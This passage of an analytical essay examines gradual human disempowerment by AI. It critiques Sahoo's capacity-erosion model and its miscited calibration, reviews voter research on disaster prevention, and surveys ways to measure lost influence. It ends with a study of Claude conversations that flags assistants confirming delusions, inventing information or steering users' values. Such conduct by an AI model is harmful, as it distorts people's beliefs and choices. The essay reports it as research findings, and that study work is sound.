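| Fast | 0.15 | 0.15 | 30% | 8–12 | 6% to 1% |

### Why capacity can never rise in the model

Both terms in the capacity equation are subtracted, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Sahoo therefore assumes irreversibility and does not derive it. Sahoo also describes a threshold above which institutions can still rebuild their expertise, but the equation allows no rebuilding on either side of it. Nor can the published equation produce the recovery in capacity that Sahoo reports under the full redesign.

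The same feature undermines Sahoo's claim that the system has two stable states, one in which institutions that start with high capacity keep delegation in check and another in which those that start with low capacity slide into complete delegation. For the high state to be stable, something has to push capacity back up after a small loss. In the equation, the capacity of an institution that keeps delegating any fixed share of its decisions declines towards zero, whatever its starting level. An institution that delegates nothing and keeps its staff practised maintains its capacity but never regains any it has lost.

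Under continued delegation, any positive values of δ and α lead to irreversible loss, because they affect only the speed of the decline. All three scenarios in the table therefore end this way, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the conclusion is robust. Testing its robustness would require varying the form of the equation.

Readers cannot reproduce the simulated times from the paper, because Sahoo gives no formula for the delegation function f and no values for S, the starting capacity or the threshold. If delegation is complete from the first year, no single threshold fits the table, because the slow scenario needs a threshold of at least 8% and the baseline needs one of at most 6%. A single threshold can fit if there is a delay before any loss begins. With a five-year delay and a threshold of 13%, the equation gives about 45, 16 and 11 years for the three scenarios, all within the reported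 ranges. A four-year delay and a threshold of 11% also fit. The reported times therefore depend on choices that Sahoo does not disclose, and readers cannot tell how much different choices would change them.

Sahoo's model is deterministic, so it produces one date for each set of inputs, yet Sahoo reports ranges without explaining what "±3 years" measures. For the standard safeguards, Sahoo gives 25 to 35 years in the text but 25±4, or 21 to 29, in the chart.

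The result for protected budgets is easier to explain. Suppose these budgets keep staff in practice, which removes α, while the institution still delegates every decision. It then loses 8% a year and takes about 40 years to fall as far as the baseline office does in 18, which is close to Sahoo's figure of 38. If delegation erodes skill mainly because people stop practising, though, δ and α measure much the same loss, and adding them counts part of it twice.

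The equation also treats disuse as all or nothing. In the tenth year of the benefits office example, caseworkers still overrule the AI system in 1,000 of 50,000 claims. Whether that counts as using their capacity determines whether the office loses 8% of it a year or 17% under full delegation, and Sahoo does not define where disuse begins.

Large parts of the argument do not appear in the equations. According to the abstract, the simulations show the three mechanisms operating across economic, political and cultural systems, but the published equations describe one institution with one level of capacity and have no variable for values. In a separate chart, AI systems with the values of 2026 diverge from human welfare by 68% by 2050, or by 25% if citizens can keep debating those values in public forums. Sahoo gives no equation for either number.

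### Whether myopia drives the model

Sahoo criticises standard safeguards because their designers treat outrage as an external shock, even though companies and politicians can profit from producing it. The model has the same weakness, because S is an external input. Sahoo acknowledges this limitation and suggests that a later version use game theory to represent people who deliberately stir up outrage.

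A more serious problem for the strong version is that S does not appear in the capacity equation. Capacity falls by the same amount whether an office delegates because of outrage, to save money or to keep up with a rival. The equations contain no time horizon either. A government with perfect foresight that delegated everything because its competitors had done so would lose 17% of its capacity a year, just as a myopic government would.

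The capacity equation therefore fits the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe as well as it fits myopia. To show that myopia is the main cause, Sahoo would have to specify how much delegation comes from salience and how much from cost, and then show that delegation stays low when salience does. That evidence would go into the function f, which Sahoo leaves unspecified.

### What a retraining term would change

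The missing recovery is easy to add. Let C run from 0 to 1, where 1 is full capacity, and let r be the fraction of the missing capacity that an institution restores each year by hiring and training. Under full delegation and disuse, the baseline equation becomes

C(t+1) = 0.83 C(t) + r(1 − C(t)).

Capacity now settles at r/(r + 0.17). If the institution restores 5% of the gap each year, it ends up with about 23% of full capacity, and if it restores 10%, it ends up with 37%. Both results are poor, but capacity can always recover in this version of the model, because delegating less shrinks the yearly loss.

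It may be too optimistic because it assumes that skilled people are always available from outside. An office that has to train its own staff needs experienced caseworkers to teach the new ones, so the gain from training depends on how much capacity remains. The added term becomes rC(t)(1 − C(t)).

Suppose such an office delegates a quarter of its decisions and keeps its staff in practice as long as it has more than half its full capacity. It then loses 2% of its capacity a year, before counting gains from training. Once it falls below half, it delegates everything and lets its remaining skills go unused, so it loses 17% a year. With r at 0.10, an office that starts above half settles at 80% of full capacity, while one that starts below half declines towards zero. This version does have the two stable states that Sahoo describes, and it uses Sahoo's values for δ and α.

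Even here, money and a change of policy can reverse the decline. The table shows how long an office at 10% of full capacity would take to get back above 50%.

| What the office changes | Time to get back above half |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Never |
| It delegates only a quarter of its decisions and keeps staff in practice | A little over 30 years |
| It quadruples its training effort | About 15 years |
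| Both | About 7 years |

The numbers depend on an invented training rate, but they show that the disagreement is about what governments will choose to fund. Sahoo would probably answer that no institution would pay for fifteen years of extra training when AI already does the work well. That prediction may be right, but the published equation applies it from the first year, when the institution still has nearly all its expertise and retraining is cheapest.

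The other disagreement is about where skilled people come from. The more optimistic version is a fairly good description of a single office that can borrow staff. Sahoo's argument is strongest when every office delegates at once and the colleges that train caseworkers close.

### Where the rates of loss come from

Sahoo presents 8% and 9% as cautious estimates from research on organisations, outsourcing and human skill. Several of the references do not support the figures attributed to them.

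For δ, Sahoo cites an experiment in which people's ability to correct an AI system supposedly declined by 10–15% a month. The experiment is described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had online workers play a game in which an AI system judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The workers gained 4 cents when they accepted a correct judgement and lost 16 cents when they accepted a wrong one. They could also press a button to get the right answer, with no gain or loss.

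Bansal and colleagues measured performance over rounds of a game, not months, and the workers generally improved. The share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100% when Marvin made mistakes only on objects of a certain kind, such as small circles, but stayed near 50% when mistakes could happen with any object. The researchers designed the game so that workers did not learn to judge the objects themselves, so it could not have measured the loss of a professional skill.

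For α, Sahoo cites evidence that complex cognitive skills decline by 10–20% a month without practice. The source is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009), which examines how people hold words in mind for a short time and argues that the passage of time is not the main reason they forget them. This has little to do with how quickly a caseworker loses her judgement, and if it is relevant at all, it is evidence against loss through time alone.

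Sahoo also credits a 1989 book by John Donahue with tracking the privatisation of British prisons and finding that the prison service lost about 8% of its capability a year. But Britain had no privately run prison in 1989. Wolds, the first in modern times, received its first prisoners on 6 April 1992, according to Bottomley and James in *From experiment to expansion*. A government speaker told the House of Commons the same that July, according to Hansard (1992), the record of its debates. The 8% figure matters because it is the only one in the calibration that matches Sahoo's δ exactly.

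The remaining mismatches are less clear-cut. Sahoo describes *Organizational Learning*, by Linda Argote and Einat Miron-Spektor (2011), as an analysis of manufacturing that found losses of 5–15% per task cycle from outsourcing. Its abstract describes a theoretical framework for how organisations turn experience into knowledge. Sahoo also cites *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), for the claim that the gap between human and AI abilities widens by 12–15% a year. Its abstract describes case studies of how people interact with machine-learning systems, and recommends involving users throughout the design. Sahoo's source for the loss of capability when staff change roles is an article by Dominic Leggett on superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity.

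The arithmetic is also inconsistent. Sahoo turns a loss of 10–15% a month into a δ of 0.10 to 0.15 a year, but a skill that shrinks by 10% every month loses 72% in a year, and one that shrinks by 15% loses 86%. Sahoo notes elsewhere that losses of 10–20% a month amount to 60–95% a year, yet still sets α at 9%. The mistake doesn't exaggerate the danger, because it makes the decline look slower than the quoted figures imply, but it means that δ and α are closer to guesses than to measurements.

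People who rely on AI may still lose skills at about these rates, but these references do not show it, so independent studies of skill loss would be needed. Sahoo says that the estimates contain "substantial uncertainty" and that proper calibration would need at least thirty years of data from many institutions.

### The budget case

Sahoo tests the capacity cascade on United States federal spending. The 2008 financial crisis forced the government to spend heavily on emergencies, and the economy later recovered. If the government had only postponed prevention, spending on it should have recovered too. Sahoo sorted figures from the Office of Management and Budget into prevention and crisis spending. Prevention includes infrastructure research, long-term planning and preparedness, while crisis spending includes disaster response, emergency relief and stimulus packages.

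By this count, spending on prevention fell 39%, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant 2020 dollars. It never returned to its earlier level, even though employment and GDP had recovered by 2012 or 2013. Sahoo takes this as a sign that prevention lost its staff and political support during the crisis and could not compete for money afterwards.

Sahoo also reports that prevention fell from about 86% of total federal spending to about 52%. This cannot be right, because if the $150 billion spent on prevention in 2007 were 86% of the total, the federal government would have spent only about $174 billion that year, and it spent well over $2 trillion. The percentages would make sense if "total" meant the two categories combined. In that case, crisis spending rose from about $24 billion to $85 billion, and the percentages don't measure prevention's share of the whole budget.

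The dollar figures are also hard to check. Sahoo describes the kinds of spending in each category but does not list the budget lines, and classifying infrastructure or stimulus money differently could change the trend. Spending could also fall for reasons other than an earlier loss of expertise in the agencies. For example, a Congress that wanted a smaller deficit might cut research and planning because few voters would notice. To distinguish these explanations, Sahoo would need data on staff and skills. The paper proposes some suitable indicators, such as how long policy experts stay in prevention jobs and how often people challenge AI recommendations, but Sahoo has not measured them.

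Even if the dollar figures are right, they fit the model poorly. A fall from $150 billion to $92 billion over 17 years is a decline of about 2.8% a year. If capacity shrank in proportion to spending, it would take about 24 years to halve, compared with under four years in the baseline simulation. Capacity may not track spending, but in that case the spending figures cannot validate the model's rates.

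Sahoo acknowledges that the case covers only one country and one period, and that smooth equations cannot represent sudden collapses or changes of regime. The case also cannot show what delegating to AI does to an institution, because AI systems did not allocate the federal budget between 2007 and 2024. At most, it shows that a government can neglect prevention for many years without AI. Sahoo could reply that social media already ranked news by how well it held attention, but the budget figures do not separate that influence from the ordinary politics of a financial crisis.

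### Weak institutions before AI

In Sahoo's account, AI starts the decline by amplifying outrage. The forum essay that questioned whether institutions are "fairly aligned" to begin with raises the same doubt about Sahoo's starting point. It accepts that delegation wears down human abilities, but argues that existing weaknesses in institutions and public understanding will make societies delegate faster and more deeply. In the United States, for example, the share of adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, and pupils' progress began to decline years before the pandemic. The essay also relies on Gilens and Page's study of public influence.

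None of this evidence directly measures whether an institution can question a decision. Literacy is at best a rough guide to how well citizens understand public affairs. Gilens and Page studied a single period, so their result suggests that public influence was low but doesn't show that it had fallen. The essay makes a plausible case that the starting level was low, but a weaker one that a general decline was already under way.

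*Wetware's Default*, another forum essay, applies similar reasoning to myopia. It traces short-termism to the human preference for quick rewards, which elections and quarterly earnings reports build into institutions. In its account, AI speeds up the resulting damage, chiefly by degrading the information people share. As evidence of skewed priorities, the essay compares $109.1 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024 with $276 million that the National Institutes of Health allocated to the ethics of AI in medicine. The ratio of nearly 400 to 1 exaggerates the imbalance because it compares a whole industry with one agency's programme. Still, the essay's causal order, in which myopia comes before AI, is more believable than Sahoo's, since the political models of delay describe governments that had no AI. Sahoo's budget figures, if correct, also fit this order better.

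An office's starting capacity has little effect on when it reaches the threshold in Sahoo's capacity equation. If delegation follows the same path, an office that starts with half the capacity reaches the threshold less than four years sooner at the baseline rates, because a full-strength office loses half its capacity in that time. Sahoo intends the effect to be larger, since weaker institutions are supposed to delegate more, but nobody can calculate how much larger without a formula for f.

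In the version where experienced staff train their successors, the outcome depends on an office's capacity when it buys an AI system. An office at 60% of its full capacity rises to 80%, while one at 40% declines towards zero. The weaker office would decline even if AI systems never amplified outrage, so better-designed news feeds would not prevent this. Delegation to AI would still cause the decline, because without it the same training would slowly restore the office's skills. But years of earlier neglect would have determined which offices were too weak to withstand delegation.

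## What election returns and survey experiments show about voters

In many models of delay, politicians neglect slow harms because voters give them little reason to address them. Researchers can test this idea with natural disasters such as floods, by comparing how voters respond to government spending beforehand to limit the damage and spending afterwards to help the victims.

### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

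Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. Relief spending included grants for clearing debris and payments to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

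Their main equation was

V = a + β₁D + β₂R + β₃P + β₄V₀ + county effect + year effect

where V is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party and V₀ is its percentage at the previous election. D, R and P are disaster damage, relief and preparedness spending per person over the previous three years, on a logarithmic scale. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a loyal Republican majority or a location on a flood plain. The year effect removes national swings. The remaining question is whether a county moves towards the president's party when it receives more money than usual.

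The table shows what the estimates imply if spending in a county rises from $1 to $10 per person. The ranges follow from the standard errors that Healy and Malhotra report.

| Federal spending | Change in vote share, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | +0.77 | +0.33 to +1.22 |
| Relief paid directly to people and businesses | +0.89 | +0.46 to +1.32 |
| Other relief, such as clearing debris | −0.09 | −0.62 to +0.45 |
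| Preparedness | −0.23 | −0.58 to +0.12 |

Disaster relief spending won about one vote per $27,000, but researchers detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending. Their estimate is precise enough to rule out a gain even a sixth as large as the one from relief.

Preparedness spending nevertheless saved far more than it cost, with each dollar avoiding an estimated $7.37 of damage in a single election cycle. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the two previous cycles, and found that 1% more spending went with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million.

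Flood defences last longer than one election cycle, but they deteriorate, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year. At those rates, the first cycle's saving counts for about two-thirds of its face value, and each later cycle's saving counts for about two-thirds as much as the one before. The discounted savings total about $15 for each dollar spent.

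This figure is rough. The margin of error in the 0.105% alone means the total could be from about $3 to $27. It also averages over past projects, so if governments chose the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would save less. But even saving $3 per dollar spent would justify spending more.

### What the correlation can and cannot show

Relief and votes could rise together for reasons other than gratitude. Counties that had given the president's party one more percentage point of the vote at the previous election received 1.8% more relief. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but a county where the president was becoming more popular for some unrelated reason might also have attracted more money. A larger limitation is that county totals do not show what any voter knew or wanted. The preparedness result would be the same whether voters were indifferent to preparedness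 spending or had never heard of it.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations. If voters forget quickly, as in Nordhaus's model, relief in the year before an election should win more votes than earlier relief, but the effects were similar. Confusion about which president deserved the credit is also unlikely to be the main reason, because voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term. Larger projects did not win votes either.

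Voters did respond to who received the money. They rewarded relief that arrived as a direct payment, but there was no sign that they rewarded collective relief such as clearing debris, even though it came just as soon after the disaster. So a preference for cheques over public works could produce much of the gap between relief and preparedness, even if voters don't neglect the future. Healy and Malhotra could not check whether voters would also reward preparedness delivered as direct payments, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending took that form.

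They still call voters myopic, meaning unwilling to pay for protection before a disaster happens. This is different from having a short horizon, and their own tests found little evidence of that. Salience bias is a better candidate explanation. They had no data on news coverage to test it, but some of their cases are consistent with it. In January 2005, experts warned that levees in California's Central Valley could fail catastrophically, but large-scale action followed only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved a measure that included $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. It won majorities even in Los Angeles and Orange counties, although most of the work would not protect them.

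Even in New Orleans, residents' interest in flood protection faded quickly, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. In late 2006, 30% of residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The first figure counts two priorities per resident and the second only one, so the real decline was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

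Governments may be able to make preparedness visible without a disaster. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favourable in counties with the programme than elsewhere. The programme may have helped President Clinton's party, though Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain the result.

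### Asking voters directly

Surveys can show how people want governments to spend money, even if they may never have noticed the actual spending. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness.

People who had lived through a disaster did not want more preparation than people who had not. Bechtel and Mannino measured exposure by asking respondents about their experience and by matching their home counties to records of injuries and economic damage. Neither measure predicted how people divided the money.

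Information had more effect than experience. One randomly chosen group read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Its members gave preparedness an average of $49.7 million, compared with $44.4 million among people who read nothing about the policy options. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally. The effect was still modest, since even the group that read about Katrina gave about half of the money to relief.

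A second experiment described a dam that would reduce flood damage by about $20 million. Respondents read that it would cost $14 million, $8 million or $2 million. Average support, on a scale from 10 to 100, rose only from 62.9 at the highest price to 67.6 at the lowest. Respondents seem to have judged whether flood protection was a good idea more than whether this dam was worth the money. Voters like these might accept a safeguard, but they would give a politician little guidance on how much to spend.

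*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, by Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% thought government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% preferred relief. Majorities favoured prevention even among Republicans and people with little trust in government. Before the survey had mentioned prevention, 30% of respondents brought it up in their own words, and 33% brought up relief.

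They also asked people to imagine a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention. The share who would "definitely" vote for this governor was 9.9 points higher than for one who had not increased prevention spending. The gain for relief spending was 1.5 points. Across the full answer scale, the gain from prevention was 3.3 times the gain from relief.

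Bechtel and Mannino stress that the 48% respondents gave to preparedness is significantly below half, and write of opposition to long-term investment. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens and his co-authors treat it as evidence of support, which is the more convincing reading. By Bechtel and Mannino's own count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. Respondents who agreed with that policy would have given preparedness about 3%.

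### Doubts about promises

Even voters who like prevention may discount benefits that arrive late. In *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), Alan Jacobs and J. Scott Matthews gave a nationally representative sample of Americans a briefing on a plan to repair Social Security, the public pension system. The plan imposed costs immediately, but the date of the benefits varied between versions of the briefing. Support was lower when the benefits came later.

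People can discount a late benefit because they are impatient or because they doubt that it will ever arrive. Jacobs and Matthews found that doubt was the main reason. Respondents who trusted the government to use money wisely showed no detectable discount for delay, while those with little trust were highly sensitive to delay. The published version, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), attributes much of this discounting to uncertainty about whether a policy will work and whether later governments will keep to it, and reports little evidence of impatience. However, few respondents were highly trusting, and only 25 chose the most trusting answer to a question about government waste.

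A patient voter can look short-sighted simply because she doubts that governments will keep a policy in place. The safeguard described earlier costs 1 and prevents harm worth 9.30 over thirty years. A voter who cares about year thirty as much as year one, but sees a 5% chance each year that a government will abandon the safeguard for good, would value it at about 3.5. Someone who trusts the government completely but discounts the future at 5% a year would value it at about the same amount. If the first voter put the yearly chance of abandonment at 20%, the safeguard would be worth only 0.40 to her, and she would be right to oppose it because that is less than it costs.

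This voter already has a long horizon, so lengthening it would not change her mind. She needs a reason to believe that the policy will survive. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, develop this point into a theory that support for public investment depends on the institutions that will carry it out. In their theory, one reason voters doubt a policy is the problem of broken promises that Kydland and Prescott described. A commitment device could therefore win over voters as well as restrain politicians.

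The evidence against impatience is not conclusive. Bechtel and Mannino found that the most patient third of their respondents gave preparedness about $2 million more than the least patient third, and rated the dam six or seven points higher. These differences held when the researchers controlled for political trust. *Measuring time preferences in large surveys* (Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) addresses the difficulty of separating a dislike of delay from doubt about the outcome. Other researchers have not always found that trust changes how people respond to delay.

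If trust does matter, voters may accept a long-term policy more readily from some levels of government than from others. Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* (2026) reports a July poll of 2,006 registered American voters, of whom 65% were confident in their local community's ability to respond to a disaster, 55% in their state government's and 34% in the federal government's. The gap suggests that a town or state might win support for a safeguard more easily than the federal government, though the poll measured confidence in emergency response rather than trust in a thirty-year promise.

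### Why surveys and elections disagree

The survey results and the election results can both be right if voters like prevention but rarely learn what their government has done about it. Survey respondents knew about the imaginary governor's spending because the researchers had described it, but most people never hear about a federal grant for flood planning.

At the top of Healy and Malhotra's range, raising preparedness spending from $1 to $10 per person gains the president's party 0.12 points. If voters who know about the spending respond as strongly as the "definitely" answers in the governor experiment, by about 10 points, little more than 1% of voters would have to know for the two results to agree. This calculation is crude, but a share that low is not absurd for spending that seldom makes the news.

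People may also exaggerate their support in surveys. Respondents knew almost nothing about the governor except this decision and whether they had been asked to imagine having voted for him or her before. In a real election, voters also weigh the economy, party loyalty and other concerns, so even a sincere preference for preparedness may change few votes if those concerns matter more to them.

Referendums fall between surveys and ordinary elections, because people cast real votes on a specific policy described on the ballot. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* identified 12 state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures had placed 11 of them on general-election ballots, and voters approved nine of those 11, or 82%, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. With so few measures, one more defeat would have put the approval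 rate for preparedness below that average. Some votes also followed a disaster. Still, the results show that voters will often pay for prevention when asked directly.

Georgia Tech's summary of this research, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), goes further and presents the referendums as showing that Americans vote for candidates who put prevention first. But a referendum is a vote on a policy, and the study's evidence about candidates comes from hypothetical governors. Healy and Malhotra's evidence from real elections still suggests that voters do not reward prevention.

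The surveys also weaken Gailmard and Patty's theory that voters punish prevention spending because they suspect waste. Respondents did not find the risk of corruption an especially persuasive reason to prefer relief. The surveys don't refute the theory, because respondents knew the money was for prevention and did not have to guess a politician's motives.

### What politicians believe about voters

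Politicians may neglect prevention because they misjudge the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, studied American state legislators and members of the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. But the legislators reported responding less to attentive voters' views on preparedness than on relief.

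Such a belief can be self-fulfilling. A legislator who thinks that nobody cares about preparedness has no reason to publicise the levee she funded. Her constituents don't hear about it, so it wins her no votes, and after the election she seems to have been right. If she understood public opinion better, she could break this cycle even without a longer term.

*Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, oversimplifies when it advises legislators that they can improve their chances of re-election by responding to this support. Federal preparedness spending brought presidents no measurable reward, so a legislator would at least have to make sure that voters knew about the spending. Project Impact is encouraging, but it is a single example.

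If fear of voters causes delay, politicians with less to fear should act sooner. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, found that members of Congress from districts hit by a hurricane were more likely to support bills for stronger environmental regulation in the following year. The change lasted and occurred mainly among members with safe seats. It was also associated with a loss of votes at later elections, which was more likely to unseat members without safe seats.

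This fits Jacobs's view that politicians need some electoral safety before they will invest in the future. It is harder to reconcile with broad public support for prevention, although environmental rules can impose costs on local firms and workers that a levee does not. Safe seats are also an imperfect test, because a member who holds one may still fear a challenger from her own party. A politician who has reached a term limit has no next election to lose, so comparing such politicians with those who can stand again would isolate the effect of elections more cleanly.

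### From floods to the loss of human influence

The finding that voters reward direct payments transfers most easily to AI. When AI replaces workers, a government can send them money, pay to keep people involved in important decisions, or do both. If voters behave as they did after disasters, the payments will win votes, but a budget for caseworkers who can decide claims without the AI system will not. Citizens could then have an income but little influence over the state, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. This could happen even if voters care about the long term, as long as they notice payments more readily than public goods.

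The results on trust probably apply to safeguards against disempowerment as well. Such safeguards require people to accept slower or more expensive services now in return for a benefit that depends on many later governments. Voters who doubt that politicians will manage a pension fund responsibly for forty years have at least as much reason to doubt that politicians will keep paying for skills that an office seldom uses. But the evidence comes almost entirely from the United States, and these doubts may be weaker in countries where people trust their government more.

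The kind of information that persuaded people about disasters would be much harder to supply about the loss of human influence. Bechtel and Mannino could point to Katrina's $100 billion cost, and Anderson and colleagues found that figures for past losses can build support without any forecast of future ones. Healy and Malhotra calculated the value of preparedness from damage records covering thousands of counties. Nobody has a comparable record of lost human influence. A campaigner for more caseworkers in the benefits office would have to rely on a forecast, which voters have good reason to trust less than the recorded cost of past damage.

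Floods and other disasters also recur, which reminds people of the danger. In Healy and Malhotra's data, 95% of counties had at least one event that caused $50,000 or more in damage during the three years before an election. Relative disempowerment may produce no such reminders, and any that do come may change little. If living through a flood does not make people more willing to pay for flood defences, having a claim wrongly refused may not lead them to support human review.

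People also agree that floods are bad. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* traces support for prevention partly to a desire to avoid human suffering and a widespread belief that governments should deal with disasters. Many voters may welcome delegation to AI because it brings faster decisions and cheaper goods, and some would see a requirement to keep human caseworkers as a way to protect the caseworkers' jobs. A government would have to persuade voters that delegation posed a danger before it could ask them to pay for prevention.

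A pollster could test whether voters would accept that argument by adapting Bechtel and Mannino's question. Respondents would divide a fixed sum between paying people who lose work to AI and keeping people able to make important decisions without it. Some would first read about an office where caseworkers had stopped overruling its AI system. Asking only whether AI worries them would reveal much less, because people can say they are worried without giving anything up. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports that people in Anderson and colleagues' survey wanted their states to spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief.

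## Whether a slow loss of human influence can be measured and noticed

A campaigner who wants the benefits office to keep its trained caseworkers needs evidence that human influence there has already fallen. Caseworkers are overruling a smaller share of the system's recommendations, but this is not enough evidence, because the share would also fall if the system improved. Most figures that researchers have proposed or collected so far are ambiguous in the same way.

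### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of their three domains. The table lists the main ones beside the nearest data that exist.

| Domain | Proposed indicator | Nearest data today |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | A few figures that AI companies publish about themselves |
| Economy | Money that AI systems spend without supervision | Little public data |
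| Culture | Share of widely consumed material that AI mainly creates | Estimates from samples, using imperfect detection software |
| Culture | How common and how close people's relationships with AI are | Surveys, and AI companies' studies of their own users |
| State | Complexity of legislation, as a guide to whether people can follow it | Counts of length, which anyone can make |
| State | AI's part in legal processes, policymaking and propaganda | Government inventories of AI systems |
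| State | Whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes | Yearly democracy scores and occasional academic studies |

The last row is closest to what the hypothesis is about, but evidence on it takes years to appear. Gilens and Page's study of public influence in the United States was published in 2014 and covered decisions up to 2002. A government that relied on such studies would learn of a loss of influence more than a decade late.

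Figures on AI use arrive sooner but are harder to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, points out that many don't separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their software, or may be building more of what they want. The post suggests interviewing the people involved and checking whether they can still predict what a system will do. By that test, an artist who can produce the particular picture they have in mind has more power than one who types prompts and picks the best result.

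Official counts of AI use in government have the same weakness. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems, and federal guidance singles out systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. This partly separates decisions from advice, but the inventories don't show what happens in each case, which is what influence depends on. The benefits office could file the same entry in year one and year ten, because its system would still officially only give advice.

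*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared. In Sahoo's political scenario, for example, elections continue and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. A democracy score based on whether elections are free and fair might not change.

RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* suggests recording who is decisive, that is, whose agreement actually settles a choice. In its model, people lose agency when fewer of them belong to decisive groups, or when AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. At the end of this process, one minimal coalition settles every choice, so a government could in principle track how far it is from that point. RAND wants researchers to design tests for these effects, which existing evaluations of capability, safety and alignment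 do not cover. In the benefits office, the rules make the caseworker decisive in every claim, but in practice she is decisive only in the claims where she would refuse to sign a bad recommendation, and nobody records how many of those there are.

### The proposed index

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index in an August 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Kulveit and others were doing most of the work. They hoped to turn the hypothesis into concrete questions that experts and skilled forecasters could answer with probabilities, so that sceptics could disagree without writing a rival paper. As of October 2026, the index does not appear to have been published. *Tracking AI Influence*, an independent website with a related aim, gathers indicators of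 AI's role in the economy, culture and society.

Duvenaud's examples show why an index of human influence is hard to build. A steep fall in sexually transmitted diseases might mean that public health had improved, or that people had withdrawn into virtual reality and rarely met. The share of GDP that goes to humans seems more reliable, but he expects people to fight over who counts as human once money depends on the answer. He also warns that the evidence can look good until the day of the loss, as it does for a turkey that the farmer feeds every morning until he slaughters it. The underlying problem is defining what it means for a group of people to want something and be unable to get it.

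Forecasters can answer narrower questions without solving that problem. For instance, they could estimate how many benefits offices will be able to process a normal week's claims in 2030 with their AI systems switched off. Such questions have clear answers when the date arrives, and a set of them might be more useful than a single score whose meaning people dispute.

### What one company found in conversations with its AI

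The largest direct measurement concerns individuals rather than institutions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs first when she otherwise would not. Or she might be short of time and ask it to write her public comment, which then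 misstates her position.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A more capable model then rated each remaining conversation none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

- **Reality distortion.** In a mild case, the assistant leaves a minor factual error uncorrected. In a severe one, it confirms a delusion or invents information.
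- **Value judgement distortion.** In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on a question of values. In a severe one, she systematically hands her moral judgements to it.
- **Action distortion.** In a mild case, the user asks whether to send a message now. In a severe one, she lets the assistant make many decisions in different parts of her life.

They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability.

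| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for value or action distortion | Between 0.01% and 0.1% each |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that reality distortion had occurred | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that action distortion had occurred | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

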